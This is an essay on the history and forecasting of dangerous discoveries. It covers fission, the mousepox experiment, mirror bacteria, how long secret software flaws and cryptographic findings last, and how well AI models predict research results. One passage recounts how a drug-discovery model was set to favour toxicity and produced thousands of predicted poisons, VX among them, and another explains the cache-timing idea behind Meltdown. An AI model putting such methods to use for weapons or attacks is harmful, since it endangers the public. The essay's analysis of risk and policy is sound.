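In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann showed that a substance they had taken for radium was barium. They reported it reluctantly and left open the possibility that a series of coincidences had misled them. Lise Meitner, who had fled from the Nazis to Sweden, worked out an explanation over Christmas with her nephew, the physicist Otto Frisch. A large nucleus behaves somewhat like a drop of liquid, and a captured neutron can make it wobble until it pinches in two. Frisch detected the fragments on January 13, 1939. *Lise Meitner and the Discovery of Nuclear Fission* (Scientific American, 1998) notes that no physical theory had predicted fission and that its discoverers had no idea it would lead to bombs and power plants.

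Other laboratories confirmed fission within days of hearing the news. Columbia University did so on January 25, and groups in Washington and Baltimore followed on January 28. In Berkeley, Luis Alvarez read about fission in a newspaper and observed it the next day. His colleague Robert Oppenheimer at first thought he had proved it impossible, but he then saw the evidence and was soon talking about bombs. Frisch's experiment would have been no harder in 1935. The confirmations show that many laboratories already had the necessary equipment, although none of them was an independent discovery.

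A bomb also required spare neutrons. On April 22 a Paris team led by Frédéric Joliot reported in *Nature* that each fission released about 3.5 neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). Badash and colleagues recount that governments heard from their scientists almost at once. Two chemists in Hamburg wrote to the German War Office on April 24 about a possible explosive. On April 26 a British minister asked for help in obtaining Belgium's uranium, and on April 29 a conference called by the German education ministry decided to secure all the uranium in Germany. The Soviet physicist Igor Tamm reportedly told students that the discovery meant a bomb could destroy a city. Fermi had already briefed the US Navy in March.

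All these people were reacting to the same published work, so the timing is weak evidence about whether they would have thought of a bomb without it. It does show that people didn't need rare insight to see the danger once the key facts were public. Szilard had foreseen this and asked physicists to withhold their results, but Joliot's team published anyway.

Many experts still doubted that anyone could build such a bomb soon. Bohr said in April 1939 that separating enough of the rare kind of uranium needed would take "the entire efforts of a country", and Henry Tizard, the British government's chief scientific adviser, thought it could not be done. In the spring of 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that a bomb would need only a few kilograms of this uranium, not tons. Their calculation revived the British effort and encouraged the American one. The American effort eventually cost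 two billion dollars, so Bohr was nearly right about the scale of the work but wrong to think that no country would undertake it.

Hiroshima was bombed six years and eight months after Hahn and Strassmann discovered nuclear fission. That was a long warning by the standards of modern biology, but governments spent much of the first year deciding whether to take it seriously.

### A virus for controlling mice

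Introduced house mice damage Australia's wildlife and are hard to control across a continent. Around the end of the 1990s, Ronald Jackson, Ian Ramshaw and their colleagues altered the mousepox virus, which infects mice but not people, hoping to make the mice infertile. The altered virus instead killed mice that should have survived, including some that had been vaccinated. Because mousepox is related to smallpox, people worried that someone might use the result to make a human disease resistant to vaccines.

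In *Cutting edge*, a first-hand account, Seamark (2001) says the team made a deadly disease more virulent by accident. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research Module 4.0*, the researchers' proposal had raised the possibility of a similar result, a virus that would suppress the immune system and kill the mice. They thought this unlikely because the mice were genetically resistant. An institutional biosafety committee reviewed the proposal, which also went to a national advisory committee for approval.

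The immunologists Arno Müllbacher and Mario Lobigs argued in *Creation of Killer Poxvirus Could Have Been Predicted* (2001) that the risk should have been obvious, and the Federation of American Scientists points to four earlier papers with related findings. Hindsight makes the relevant papers easier to pick out, but the proposal had already named the outcome, and the researchers misjudged how likely it was.

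The reviewers were also considering a somewhat different danger, the risk to people and the environment from the experiment itself. A mouse virus in a secure laboratory presents little risk to people. The greater danger was that somebody might apply the finding to another virus, and a committee could have missed this even if it was right about the safety of the laboratory.

Individual accidents of this kind are hard to predict, but some are likely when a research system approves enough experiments. If a committee approves 100 projects and each has an independent 2% chance of a dangerous result, the chance of at least one such result is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, even though the committee would be right to judge each project unlikely to produce one.

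The team decided to publish in 2001. According to *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, the Australian government reasoned that another group might alter a contagious virus in a similar way without realizing what it could create. Publication warned those researchers, but it also informed anyone who wanted to cause harm, and the paper treats the case as an example of how hard such decisions are. People outside the project received no warning until after the experiment had worked.

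A newer American policy is meant to catch such work earlier. In July 2026 the United States Government (2026) announced that it would stop funding several kinds of high-risk biology because it judged that their possible benefits do not outweigh the risks. The Chinese news article *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (虎嗅网, 2026) reports that the policy applies to all pathogens and bars research that could help them spread or evade the immune system. Researchers have to identify dangerous projects before applying for funding, and an independent board will review those projects.

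Such a board might have stopped the mousepox project, but only if someone had recognized that the possibility in the proposal was serious. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long favored stricter oversight, said the policy could prove either too loose or too strict. There is already some evidence that it is too strict. About half of the 40 projects suspended in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

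### A drug-discovery model in reverse

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, used AI to look for new medicines. Its software proposed molecules and predicted their effects, including toxicity, so that chemists could avoid harmful ones. In 2021 the organizers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons asked the company to talk about how such technology might be misused.

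To prepare the talk, the company's researchers made the software favor toxicity instead of penalizing it, as Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos and colleagues described in *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (2022). In under six hours, the software produced 40,000 molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic. They included the nerve agent VX, other known chemical weapons and many unfamiliar molecules. The researchers did not make any of them.

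They wrote that the idea of misuse "had never previously struck us", although some of them had worked in the field for decades. They were vaguely aware of security concerns about work with pathogens or poisons, but assumed these did not apply to work done on computers.

Critics doubted that the result mattered much in practice. A predicted poison may be harmless or impossible to make, and nobody tested the predictions, so nobody knows how many are correct. Extremely lethal chemical weapons also already exist. As with CRISPR, the harder steps are producing, handling and spreading a weapon, and a list of molecules helps with none of them. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained chemists and a well-known nerve agent when it attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995. The attack killed more than a dozen people, far fewer than such an agent could kill.

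I think the critics are right about the immediate danger. The strongest reply is that new chemicals could be harder to control because authorities partly rely on lists of known ones, and that AI may eventually help with the other steps too. The study's more lasting lesson is about foresight. The experts already had the data and methods they needed to see the problem, but they didn't look for it until the conference organizers raised the question, and then the answer took less than a day of computing.

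This also made it an unusually good warning, because the researchers published it before anyone was known to have used such software to make a weapon. Governments have so far preferred to monitor comparable work in biology rather than prohibit it. The 2026 American policy does not bar funding for biological research that uses AI. According to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), the White House will convene an interagency group to follow developments, including research done entirely on computers.

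### Mirror bacteria

In December 2024 scientists warned of the danger of mirror bacteria, which may still be decades away. Many of the molecules of life come in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each. Nobody has made one, and *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) describes mirror life as strictly hypothetical for now.

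Scientists first saw mirror organisms as promising, partly because they expected them to be safe. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* reports that George Church and Ed Regis proposed them in the book *Regenesis* as a self-contained system that would not interact with other life. Industry could use them without worrying about infections, because natural viruses could not attack them.

The same isolation makes mirror bacteria dangerous. Immune systems recognize many microbes by the shapes of their molecules and might fail to recognize or destroy mirror versions. Natural predators might also fail to control them. *Microbial Primer* argues that mirror bacteria could find enough usable nutrients inside animals and plants to grow there, and that they would be extremely dangerous even without making toxins. It concludes that neither secure laboratories nor medical countermeasures could currently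 reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

Thirty-eight scientists issued the warning about mirror life, according to CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir*. One of them, Kate Adamala, had been working toward a mirror cell herself and stopped. According to *Mirror life at the crossroads*, an account of discussions in Japan, the scientists estimated that mirror life might be possible in 10 to 30 years and argued that nobody should create it unless new evidence removed the concerns. Experts have been poor at predicting when other inventions would arrive, so the estimate deserves little confidence, but even its early end leaves several years to prepare.

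*Wired* magazine raised the possible danger before the scientists did, in a 2010 article titled *Mirror-Image Cells Could Transform Science—or Kill Us All*. The new development in 2024 was a detailed published analysis by specialists in immunology, ecology and other fields, who had examined the question together.

Several official bodies have since responded. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for ‘mirror life’ bio-hazards* reports that the British government's science office held an expert meeting in January 2025, chaired by the chief scientific adviser. Germany's Central Commission for Biological Safety endorsed the scientists' recommendations in September 2025, and UNESCO's bioethics committee discussed the risks in a 2025 report. Scientists also held meetings on the subject in Paris and Manchester.

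The most concrete decision came in July 2026, when the American policy barred federal funding for mirror-life research. The policy is planned to start in mid-November, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. It does not yet restrict privately funded work, though the government has said it will look into doing so. 虎嗅网 reports that by September no government had passed a law against the research itself, and that scientists disagreed about whether to ban it at this stage.

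There are reasonable objections to the warning. *The promise and peril of mirror bacteria* emphasizes the possible benefits and notes that the behavior of mirror bacteria in laboratories and clinics is still uncertain. The British meeting also recorded that scientists would not understand many of the risks unless mirror life existed. The prediction will remain untested if everyone follows the advice not to create it.

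Even so, abstaining seems sensible because it gives up relatively little. Chemists can make mirror-image drugs without a living mirror cell, and no country is known to need mirror bacteria for its defense. Physicists in 1939 faced a much harder choice because they feared that Germany would build a bomb if they did not. Biologists will find it difficult to decide which research on mirror molecules brings them too close to making a mirror cell.

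### Which surprises left signs

Dangerous uses emerged in four ways in these cases and in the history of CRISPR. Some cases belong in more than one row.

| Kind of surprise | Examples | Signs beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental finding | Fission, mousepox | Odd results, unanswered suggestions, a risk named in a proposal |
| Reversed purpose | The 2022 toxic-molecule study | A tool that already measured the harm it was meant to avoid |
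| Fall in cost or skill | CRISPR, the 1940 estimate for a bomb | Prices, orders and numbers of users for CRISPR; none for the bomb until someone did the calculation |
| Combination of known parts | Fission with Szilard's chain reaction, mirror bacteria | Published work on the parts, and sometimes a proposal to combine them |

Accidental discoveries had the weakest advance signs. The unexplained results from uranium were real evidence of fission, but laboratories produce odd results all the time, and most come from mistakes or faulty equipment. Nobody seems to have counted how many equally strange results in 1930s nuclear physics led to no discovery.

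Harmful uses that simply reverse a tool's purpose should be much easier to anticipate. Software that predicts which molecules are toxic, or a test that finds weaknesses in a vaccine, necessarily contains information about how to do harm. An observer can look for such tools without predicting any discovery. The search would produce many false alarms, because knowing what would cause harm is often far from being able to do it.

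A gradual fall in cost leaves the clearest record, such as Addgene's orders for CRISPR, and forecasters are relatively good at extending trends. But the cost can also fall suddenly, or turn out to have been much lower than everyone assumed. The 1940 calculation showed that a bomb needed kilograms of uranium rather than tons, which forecasters could not have learned from any trend in uranium's price.

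Dangerous combinations are hard to predict because, although all the parts may be in print, there are too many ways to put them together. A list of 1,000 known techniques contains 499,500 possible pairs and about 166 million groups of three. Mirror bacteria were easier to pick out because enthusiasts had already proposed making them. Researchers often announce what they hope to build many years before they can build it, so their stated goals are a good place to look for dangers, including the goals of projects that supporters consider especially safe.

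## How soon does someone else find a discovery that is kept secret?

Joliot's team ignored Szilard's request for silence in 1939, so nobody found out how much time secrecy would have gained. That depends on how quickly others make the same discovery independently. Secret discoveries are a better test of this rate than open science, where publication stops most researchers who would have repeated the work. If the first discoverer stays silent, rivals keep working, and their successes can be counted as rediscoveries.

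Historians learn of a secret discovery only if somebody eventually reveals it, so their lists omit any that have been neither rediscovered nor declassified. Famous cases therefore probably make rediscovery look faster than it is. This is less of a problem for software flaws, because researchers have studied whole collections of them.

### Two collections of software flaws

A zero-day is a software flaw that the software's maker does not know about and so has had no days to fix. Governments keep some zero-days secret to spy on other people's computers. The secrecy is harder to justify if criminals or foreign spies are likely to find the same flaws.

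*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) covers a private stockpile of about 200 zero-days that a group of flaw hunters built up between 2002 and 2016. Ablon and Bogart checked how many of the flaws other people had since found and made public. According to CyberScoop, the share was 0.87% after 90 days, 5.7% after a year and 40% over the whole 14 years. The average flaw stayed secret for 6.9 years.

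These figures don't fit a single constant rate. At 5.7% a year, the average flaw would last more than 17 years, whereas an average life of 6.9 years implies a rate of about 14%. One likely reason is that a stockpile at any moment contains many flaws that have already survived for years, which tend to be harder to find. The 40% is also lower than the real risk over 14 years, because the group added flaws throughout the period and the later ones had less time to come out. The data therefore fit a yearly rate anywhere from about 6% to 14%.

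Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, instead used public records of more than 4,300 flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android phone system and the encryption library OpenSSL. More than one party had reported 12.7% of the flaws overall, ranging from 10.8% for Chrome to 21.9% for Android. People still quote a higher figure from the first version of the paper. *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery* (2017) gives that figure as 15% to 20% within a year. Herr and Schneier (2017), in *What You See Is What You Get*, acknowledged two mistakes in the first version soon after it appeared, and the revision that October has the lower numbers above.

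The two studies differ partly because they counted different events. Ablon and Bogart could detect a rediscovery only if it became public. They would have recorded a flaw as still secret even if a foreign intelligence service had also found it and kept quiet. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that their measure does not quite answer the question that most concerns critics of government stockpiles. The true rate of rediscovery must be at least as high as the one they measured, and could be much higher.

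Herr and colleagues studied flaws that people had reported to the software's maker, often for a reward. Duplicates are common because many hunters examine the same popular programs with similar tools. For Android and Chrome, more than 60% of the duplicates came within a month of the first disclosure. But the maker usually fixes a reported flaw within months, and after that nobody can find it again. The 12.7% is therefore not really a yearly rate, and would probably have been higher if the flaws had stayed unfixed for years.

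The flaws were different too. A group building a stockpile wants flaws that will last, while a hunter paid per report has reason to take the ones that are easy to find. Lawfare's *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities* compares short-lived flaws to bread and long-lasting ones to salted herring. Because flaws vary in this way, an average rate of rediscovery can mislead someone deciding whether to keep a particular one secret.

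### Searching with AI

Both studies were done before AI could find serious flaws. AI could raise the rediscovery rate by letting many more people search and by making their searches more alike, since people who use the same model will tend to find the same things.

In May 2025, the security researcher Sean Heelan tested whether OpenAI's o3 model could find a flaw that he had already found by hand in the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system). He gave the model the relevant 3,300 or so lines of code and asked it 100 times to look for flaws. The model found the known flaw in eight runs. At that rate, somebody who ran it 50 times on the same code would have a 98% chance of finding the flaw at least once. They would also need to sort through false alarms, which o3 produced in 28 runs, and to know which code to examine. When Heelan gave the model about four times as much code, it found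 the flaw only once in 100 runs, though it also found a similar one that he hadn't noticed.

Willy Tarreau, who helps handle security reports for the Linux kernel, wrote that by early 2026 the reports had risen from two or three a week to between five and ten a day, and that most were now correct. He added that different people were reporting the same bug almost daily, which he had not seen before. This is good evidence that duplicate finds have become more common, but weaker evidence about the rediscovery rate for a given flaw, because the total number of reports rose so much. Nobody seems to have repeated either of the 2017 studies on recent data.

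AI's effect on an old stockpile of secret flaws is also uncertain. If AI mostly finds easy flaws, software makers will fix those and the hard ones will stay secret. But a 2026 model might find a flaw that other people have missed for ten years, so a flaw's age is now weaker evidence that it will stay secret.

### Meltdown and Spectre

Even before AI, flaws in computer chips showed how misleading a flaw's age can be. To save time, a modern processor starts work before establishing whether the work is needed or even allowed. If it isn't, the processor discards the result, but traces remain in the cache, a small and very fast memory. A program can detect these traces by timing its reads of different pieces of data. The Meltdown attack used this to let an ordinary program read memory reserved for the operating system, and the Spectre attack used it to make other programs leak their own data.

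The Meltdown security flaw affected most Intel processors made since 1995, but nobody is known to have noticed it for 22 years. Jann Horn of Google reported it and another flaw, Spectre, to the chip makers on June 1, 2017. A group that included the cryptographer Paul Kocher found Spectre independently that year. By early December, teams at Graz University of Technology and the German company Cyberus Technology had each reported Meltdown too.

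The secret lasted about six months from June 2017. Someone who knew then only that the flaw had gone unreported for 22 years might have guessed a rediscovery rate of under 5% a year, and given the secret an even chance of lasting another 15 years. That guess would have been wrong because the flaw had not been equally easy to find all that time. In 2014, researchers published a particularly precise way of reading traces in the cache, so the flaw had perhaps been practical to find for only three years. When somebody finds an old flaw, that is a sign that the tools for finding it have arrived and that others may soon find it too.

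The discoverers were not completely independent. In July 2017 the researcher Anders Fogh published an account of a failed attempt to read protected memory in this way, and both the Graz and Cyberus teams followed it up. The Graz team had also designed a defense against a milder attack, and began to suspect that a worse attack existed when developers at Intel, Amazon and Google suddenly took a strong interest in the defense. Work on fixing the secret flaw had therefore helped to reveal it. This happened again when outsiders worked out much of the problem from changes to Linux, and the companies had to announce it on January 3, 2018, six days earlier than planned.

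### Public-key cryptography

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages had to share a secret key beforehand. Public-key cryptography removed that need. The recipient publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and keeps a second, private key to decrypt it.

James Ellis of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, showed in January 1970 that public-key encryption was possible in principle. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in November 1973, based on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Neither could publish. In the United States, a student named Ralph Merkle thought of a version of the idea in 1974, and Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published theirs in November 1976. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman devised the method now called RSA, which is essentially Cocks's, in April 1977.

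The general idea therefore stayed secret for five to seven years, depending on whether Merkle's version counts, and the practical method for about three and a half. GCHQ did not reveal that it had been first until December 1997. It had told its American counterpart, the National Security Agency (NSA), about the work, so a leak was possible, but no evidence has emerged that the academics knew of it.

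Other secrets in the same field lasted longer. By 1974 designers at IBM knew of differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of attacking ciphers by comparing the encrypted versions of pairs of similar messages. They kept it secret at the NSA's request. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published it around 1990, about 16 years later. Few people outside government studied cipher design in the 1970s, which probably explains much of the difference.

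### The hydrogen bomb

In early 1951 Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam worked out how an ordinary atomic bomb could set off a much larger fusion explosion in a separate stage. Four countries besides the United States later tested weapons of the same general kind.

| Country | First successful two-stage test in the megaton range | Years after the American test |
|---|---|---|
| United States | November 1952 | – |
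| Soviet Union | November 1955 | 3 |
| Britain | November 1957 | 5 |
| China | June 1967 | 15 |
| France | August 1968 | 16 |

The Soviet, British, French and Chinese hydrogen bombs are much weaker evidence of independent discovery than the cryptography. The physicist Klaus Fuchs, who had worked on the American bomb, passed early American ideas about fusion weapons to the Soviet Union in 1948. He could not have betrayed Teller and Ulam's idea, because he was already in a British prison when they had it, but historians disagree about how much the earlier material helped. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos during the war and knew some of the same early ideas. A British official reportedly hinted to French scientists in 1967 that they were on the right track. China probably has the best claim to independence, although the Soviet Union had helped with its nuclear program in the 1950s.

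Testing also gave away information. Fallout from an explosion contains clues to how the weapon worked, and the 1952 test showed every government, including the Soviet one, that a hydrogen bomb was possible. The three-year gap therefore measures how long a rival with a large budget, and perhaps some stolen hints, needs to find a mechanism once it knows that one exists. A country that had kept the idea secret and never tested it might have had longer before a rival found it.

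Secrecy kept the main principle of the hydrogen bomb from the public for 28 years, compared with about three years for the Soviet Union. Howard Morland, a journalist with little scientific training, worked it out in 1979 from published sources and interviews. The US government sued to stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing his article, but dropped the case after others published similar material.

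### The cryptographic findings of 2026

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had "separately found weaknesses" in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies had restricted access to the findings and reported the weaknesses to the US government, which had referred to them in public three days before the announcement. By contrast, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had openly described an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme that nobody had yet deployed.

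The December announcement may not be a new multiple discovery, although *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the discoveries as independent. The companies did not say that they had found the *same* weaknesses, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates. "Separately" would also be accurate if each had found something different. A few days later, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Identified, OpenAI Reproduced Elliptic-Curve Weakness* (2026) reported that Anthropic had found a weakness in October and that OpenAI had reproduced much of the result in November. If so, the gap was about a month, the shortest of any case here. But the article names no source, and OpenAI could have reproduced the result after hearing about it.

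The day before the announcement, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser had argued that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few AI laboratories. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, favors caution in disclosing discoveries that threaten systems in use, but opposes slowing the research, since adversaries could make the same discoveries anyway. She has a commercial interest in the subject, having co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the history of public-key cryptography supports her. Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, guesses that a Chinese model will find the weakness within months or a year. Wang also suspects that the NSA had known about it for a decade, in which case AI rediscovered a much older secret. Both are conjectures, though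 the first is plausible because rival models have been improving quickly.

The companies also had to decide how much to reveal to people who needed to protect themselves. On December 2 the NSA urged operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. The companies say these methods rest on different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses. The same day, in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) inferred from the wording that 256-bit elliptic curves, which are widely used for encryption and digital signatures, were probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers had believed. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure, because the agency's earlier guidance had already preferred the same alternatives. Like the 1952 test, the warning shows anyone trying to repeat the discovery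 that there is something to find. If Valsorda is right, it also shows them which part of cryptography to search.

### How much time suppression buys

If the rediscovery rate stays constant, it is easy to calculate how long a secret is likely to last. The last row of this table uses an illustrative rate for a crowded field in which many teams search with capable AI, because nobody has measured the actual rate.

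| Yearly rate | Where it comes from | Even chance of lasting | Still secret after 5 years | Still secret after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | Ordinary research papers | 23 years | 86% | 74% |
| 5.7% | Zero-day stockpile, share found in a year | 12 years | 75% | 56% |
| 14% | Zero-day stockpile, average life | 5 years | 47% | 22% |
| 50% | Illustration | 1 year | 3% | 0.1% |

For an important discovery that capable people have reason to look for, the middle rows seem the best guide, and the historical cases roughly agree with them. Suppression would usually have delayed rediscovery by three to twelve years. A secret might last decades if hardly anyone is interested in the problem, but after Meltdown it would be unwise to count on more than six months to a year in a field where several teams have the same new tools. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved up their own systems' switch to post-quantum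 cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027. They evidently don't want their security to depend on the secret lasting longer than that.

Theft and leaks shorten these times. The NSA had exploited a Windows flaw for years with a tool called EternalBlue before a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April 2017. Microsoft had issued a fix a month earlier, but many organizations had not installed it. In May the WannaCry attack used the tool to disable hundreds of thousands of computers, including some in British hospitals.

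Keeping many secrets is also much harder than keeping one. Suppose a government suppresses 20 dangerous discoveries, each with an independent 5.7% chance of being rediscovered each year. The chance that none is rediscovered is 31% over one year (0.943²⁰) and 0.3% over five. So a policy that works well for a typical secret would almost certainly fail for at least one of the 20 within five years.

The value of the delay depends on what people can do with it. Engineers can fix a software flaw in weeks and replace a weak cipher in months or years, so a short delay may be enough if they start at once. The hydrogen bomb had no such technical fix, because nobody could change the physics behind it. The United States and the Soviet Union could have used the three years before the Soviet test to negotiate a ban on testing, which some American scientists proposed in 1952, but the United States went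 ahead with its own test that November.

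## Can AI systems predict discoveries before people make them?

A government can keep a discovery secret only after somebody has made it. To prepare any earlier, it has to predict the discovery, which people have mostly done badly. AI systems can read far more research than any person, so they might do better. How well they do depends on how much of the answer the question already contains. In 2010, for example, someone could have asked about CRISPR in three ways:

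- Will experiments show that one protein cuts the viral DNA, or that several have to work together?
- Which of these 50 bacterial defenses is most likely to become a tool for editing genes?
- What will biologists use to edit genes in 2015?

Choosing between two stated results is the easiest task, since a random guess is right half the time. Ranking a list of candidates is harder. Predicting a discovery without being given any candidates is hardest, and it is what a defender needs most.

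### Judging between two results

Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, tested how well language models and neuroscientists could judge which findings were real. Their test, BrainBench, has 200 questions based on recent abstracts from the *Journal of Neuroscience*. Each question pairs a real abstract with a copy that has the same background and methods but a different finding. Language models picked the real abstract 81% of the time on average, compared with 63% for neuroscientists. Even the neuroscientists who rated their own expertise highest scored 66%.

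A language model assigns a probability to every word that might come next. Luo's team used these probabilities to measure how surprising each abstract was to the model, and counted the less surprising one as its choice rather than asking it which was right. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on text in reverse order also did very well, which suggests that they pick up patterns across many papers instead of reasoning as a neuroscientist would. Such models can still be useful to a forecaster, but there is less reason to trust them on discoveries that break those patterns.

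In AI research itself, the results were more mixed. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, described two methods at a time and asked which had performed better on standard tests. Neither OpenAI's o3 model nor 25 human experts did better than guessing. The experts were right 48.9% of the time on questions about language processing. But a version of GPT-4.1 that the team trained on 6,000 earlier comparisons, and that could look up related papers, was right on 64.4% of those questions and 77% of the full set. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) likewise found that small models trained on past comparisons could match or beat the leading ones, though only in language processing.

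Practice on thousands of similar outcomes evidently mattered more than general ability. That is discouraging for anyone worried about catastrophes, because there have not been thousands of catastrophic discoveries to practice on.

### Ranking materials and the people who study them

Tshitoyan, Dagdelen and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature*, tried to predict the next materials that researchers would study as thermoelectrics, which turn heat into electricity. They used Word2vec, a program that represents each word as a list of 200 numbers and gives similar lists to words that appear in similar contexts. They trained it on about 3.3 million abstracts without programming in any chemistry. It still correctly completed the analogy that the alloy NiFe is to "ferromagnetic" as IrMn is to "antiferromagnetic".

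To rank materials, the team measured how closely each one's list, *a*, pointed in the same direction as the list for "thermoelectric", *b*:

similarity = (*a* · *b*) ÷ (length of *a* × length of *b*)

A material could score highly even if no abstract had mentioned it alongside thermoelectricity. One compound ranked near the top because it often appeared near "chalcogenide" and "band gap", terms that also often appear near "thermoelectric".

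The team then tested whether this would have worked in the past. They made 18 versions of the collection, each limited to abstracts published before a given year from 2001 to 2018, and took the 50 highest-ranked unstudied materials from each. These materials were eight times as likely to be studied within five years as a randomly chosen material, and three times as likely as a randomly chosen material with a band gap, a property most thermoelectrics have. The second comparison is fairer, because a chemist would already know to look for a band gap.

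Of the five materials that the 2009 version of the program ranked highest, CuGaTe₂ appeared in print in 2012 and is now among the best thermoelectrics known. Researchers took eight or nine years to study two others, and had not studied the remaining two, which contain expensive or toxic elements. The program could identify promising materials, but not predict when or whether anyone would try them.

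Sourati and Evans (2023), in *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence*, improved the forecasts by taking into account which scientists had studied what. If two materials are equally promising, researchers will probably first test the one that somebody in the field already knows about. The model takes random walks through a network of papers, from the word "thermoelectric" to a scientist who has written about it, then to a coauthor, then to a material the coauthor has studied. The materials it reaches most often rank highest. Its forecasts had roughly twice the precision of those from a copy of Tshitoyan's method.

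The improvement is good evidence for Merton's view that a discovery depends on who is working nearby as well as on existing knowledge. It also means that part of the model's success comes from predicting people's habits. Sourati and Evans could reverse the model to look for "alien" hypotheses, their term for promising ideas that no scientist was well placed to notice. Waiting to see whether people discover these ideas is a poor test, because the model selects ideas that people probably wouldn't discover for a long time.

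Both methods can rank only materials and properties that are already in the literature. Neither could have named thermoelectricity before anyone had observed it.

### Naming an approach without a list

*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 4,760 advances from January 2024 to March 2026 in eight fields, using several kinds of question about the same advances. One advance was a way to strengthen the painkilling effect of morphine and fentanyl in mice without worsening their side effects on breathing and the heart. The models had to say whether such an advance would happen by a given date, pick the approach from four options, propose an approach themselves and predict the date.

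These are the scores of GPT-5.4, the best of the six at picking an approach, on advances from after its training data ended:

| Question | GPT-5.4 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Will it happen? | 49% right | 50% by guessing |
| Which of four approaches will work? | 79% right | 25% by guessing |
| Propose an approach | 3.3 out of 10 for matching the real one | 2.2 for the older GPT-4o |
| When will it appear? | Typically 6.5 months too late | 26 months too late for GPT-4o |

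GPT-5.4 was good at recognizing the right approach but seldom came up with it. Newer models' proposals were much more detailed and original than GPT-4o's, but only slightly closer to what scientists did. A proposal can differ from what scientists did and still work. Parsons's steam turbine would have scored badly as a prediction of de Laval's, but both turbines worked. Nobody tested the models' proposals, so some may be workable approaches that scientists haven't tried.

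The yes-or-no result is limited evidence about forecasting, because GPT-5.4 also scored only about 50% on advances from before its cut-off. The difficulty therefore cannot be mainly in predicting the future. The researchers made the false versions by altering details of real findings, and a model might miss such details even if it had read about the subject. The predicted dates were late partly because the researchers included only advances that had happened by March 2026, so a forecaster who sensibly allowed for delays would look too pessimistic on average.

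In a smaller comparison on 100 advances in AI, people with the same information as GPT-4o did better. They answered 73% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, against 52.5% for the model, and picked the right approach 67% of the time, against 40%. But the people answered after the advances had been made, with instructions to skip any they recognized, and GPT-4o was already an old model. None of the six models is among the best available now.

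*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes the most impressive example of an AI naming an unpublished discovery. Biologists at Imperial College London asked Co-Scientist, a Google system that proposes hypotheses, why certain pieces of mobile DNA turn up in many species of bacteria. They had found the answer but not yet published it: the DNA travels in particles that pick up tails from different viruses, and the tails let it enter different bacteria. Co-Scientist's top suggestion was the same. However, the system had an earlier paper in which the biologists reported that this DNA takes virus tails, so it started with much of the answer as well as the question. The remaining step, which took the biologists years, was to drop their assumption that the DNA could take tails only from viruses in the same cell.

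### When the answer is in the training data

A model that has read about a discovery can appear to predict it. Researchers call this problem leakage, and it is hard to rule out because nobody can list everything a large model has read. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that a model had solved ten open problems from a famous list by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Mentat's *The redemption proof* (2026) recounts that Thomas Bloom, who maintains an archive of the problems, soon pointed out that the model had found solutions already in print.

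The usual precaution is to test a model only on events from after its training data ends. Wen and colleagues used test questions in which at least one of the two ideas dated from after June 1, 2024, GPT-4.1's cut-off. *SciPredict* (2026), a test of predicting experiments in the natural sciences, uses papers published after March 2025. It also turns off web search, since a model could otherwise look up the paper.

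Publication dates are an imperfect guide, because many results circulate as preprints or conference talks months before a journal prints them. Luo's team therefore also looked for signs that the models had memorized the abstracts, and found none. Testing on unpublished results is safer. The system that Wen and colleagues built was right 63.6% of the time on unpublished projects, compared with 77% on published ones. Leakage might explain some of that drop, but many of the unpublished ideas came from an AI and may have been harder to judge for other reasons.

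Telling a model to forget later events is a much weaker method. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) examines prompts that instruct a model to answer as if its knowledge ended in a certain year. The later knowledge is still in the model and can affect its answer even if the answer never mentions a later event.

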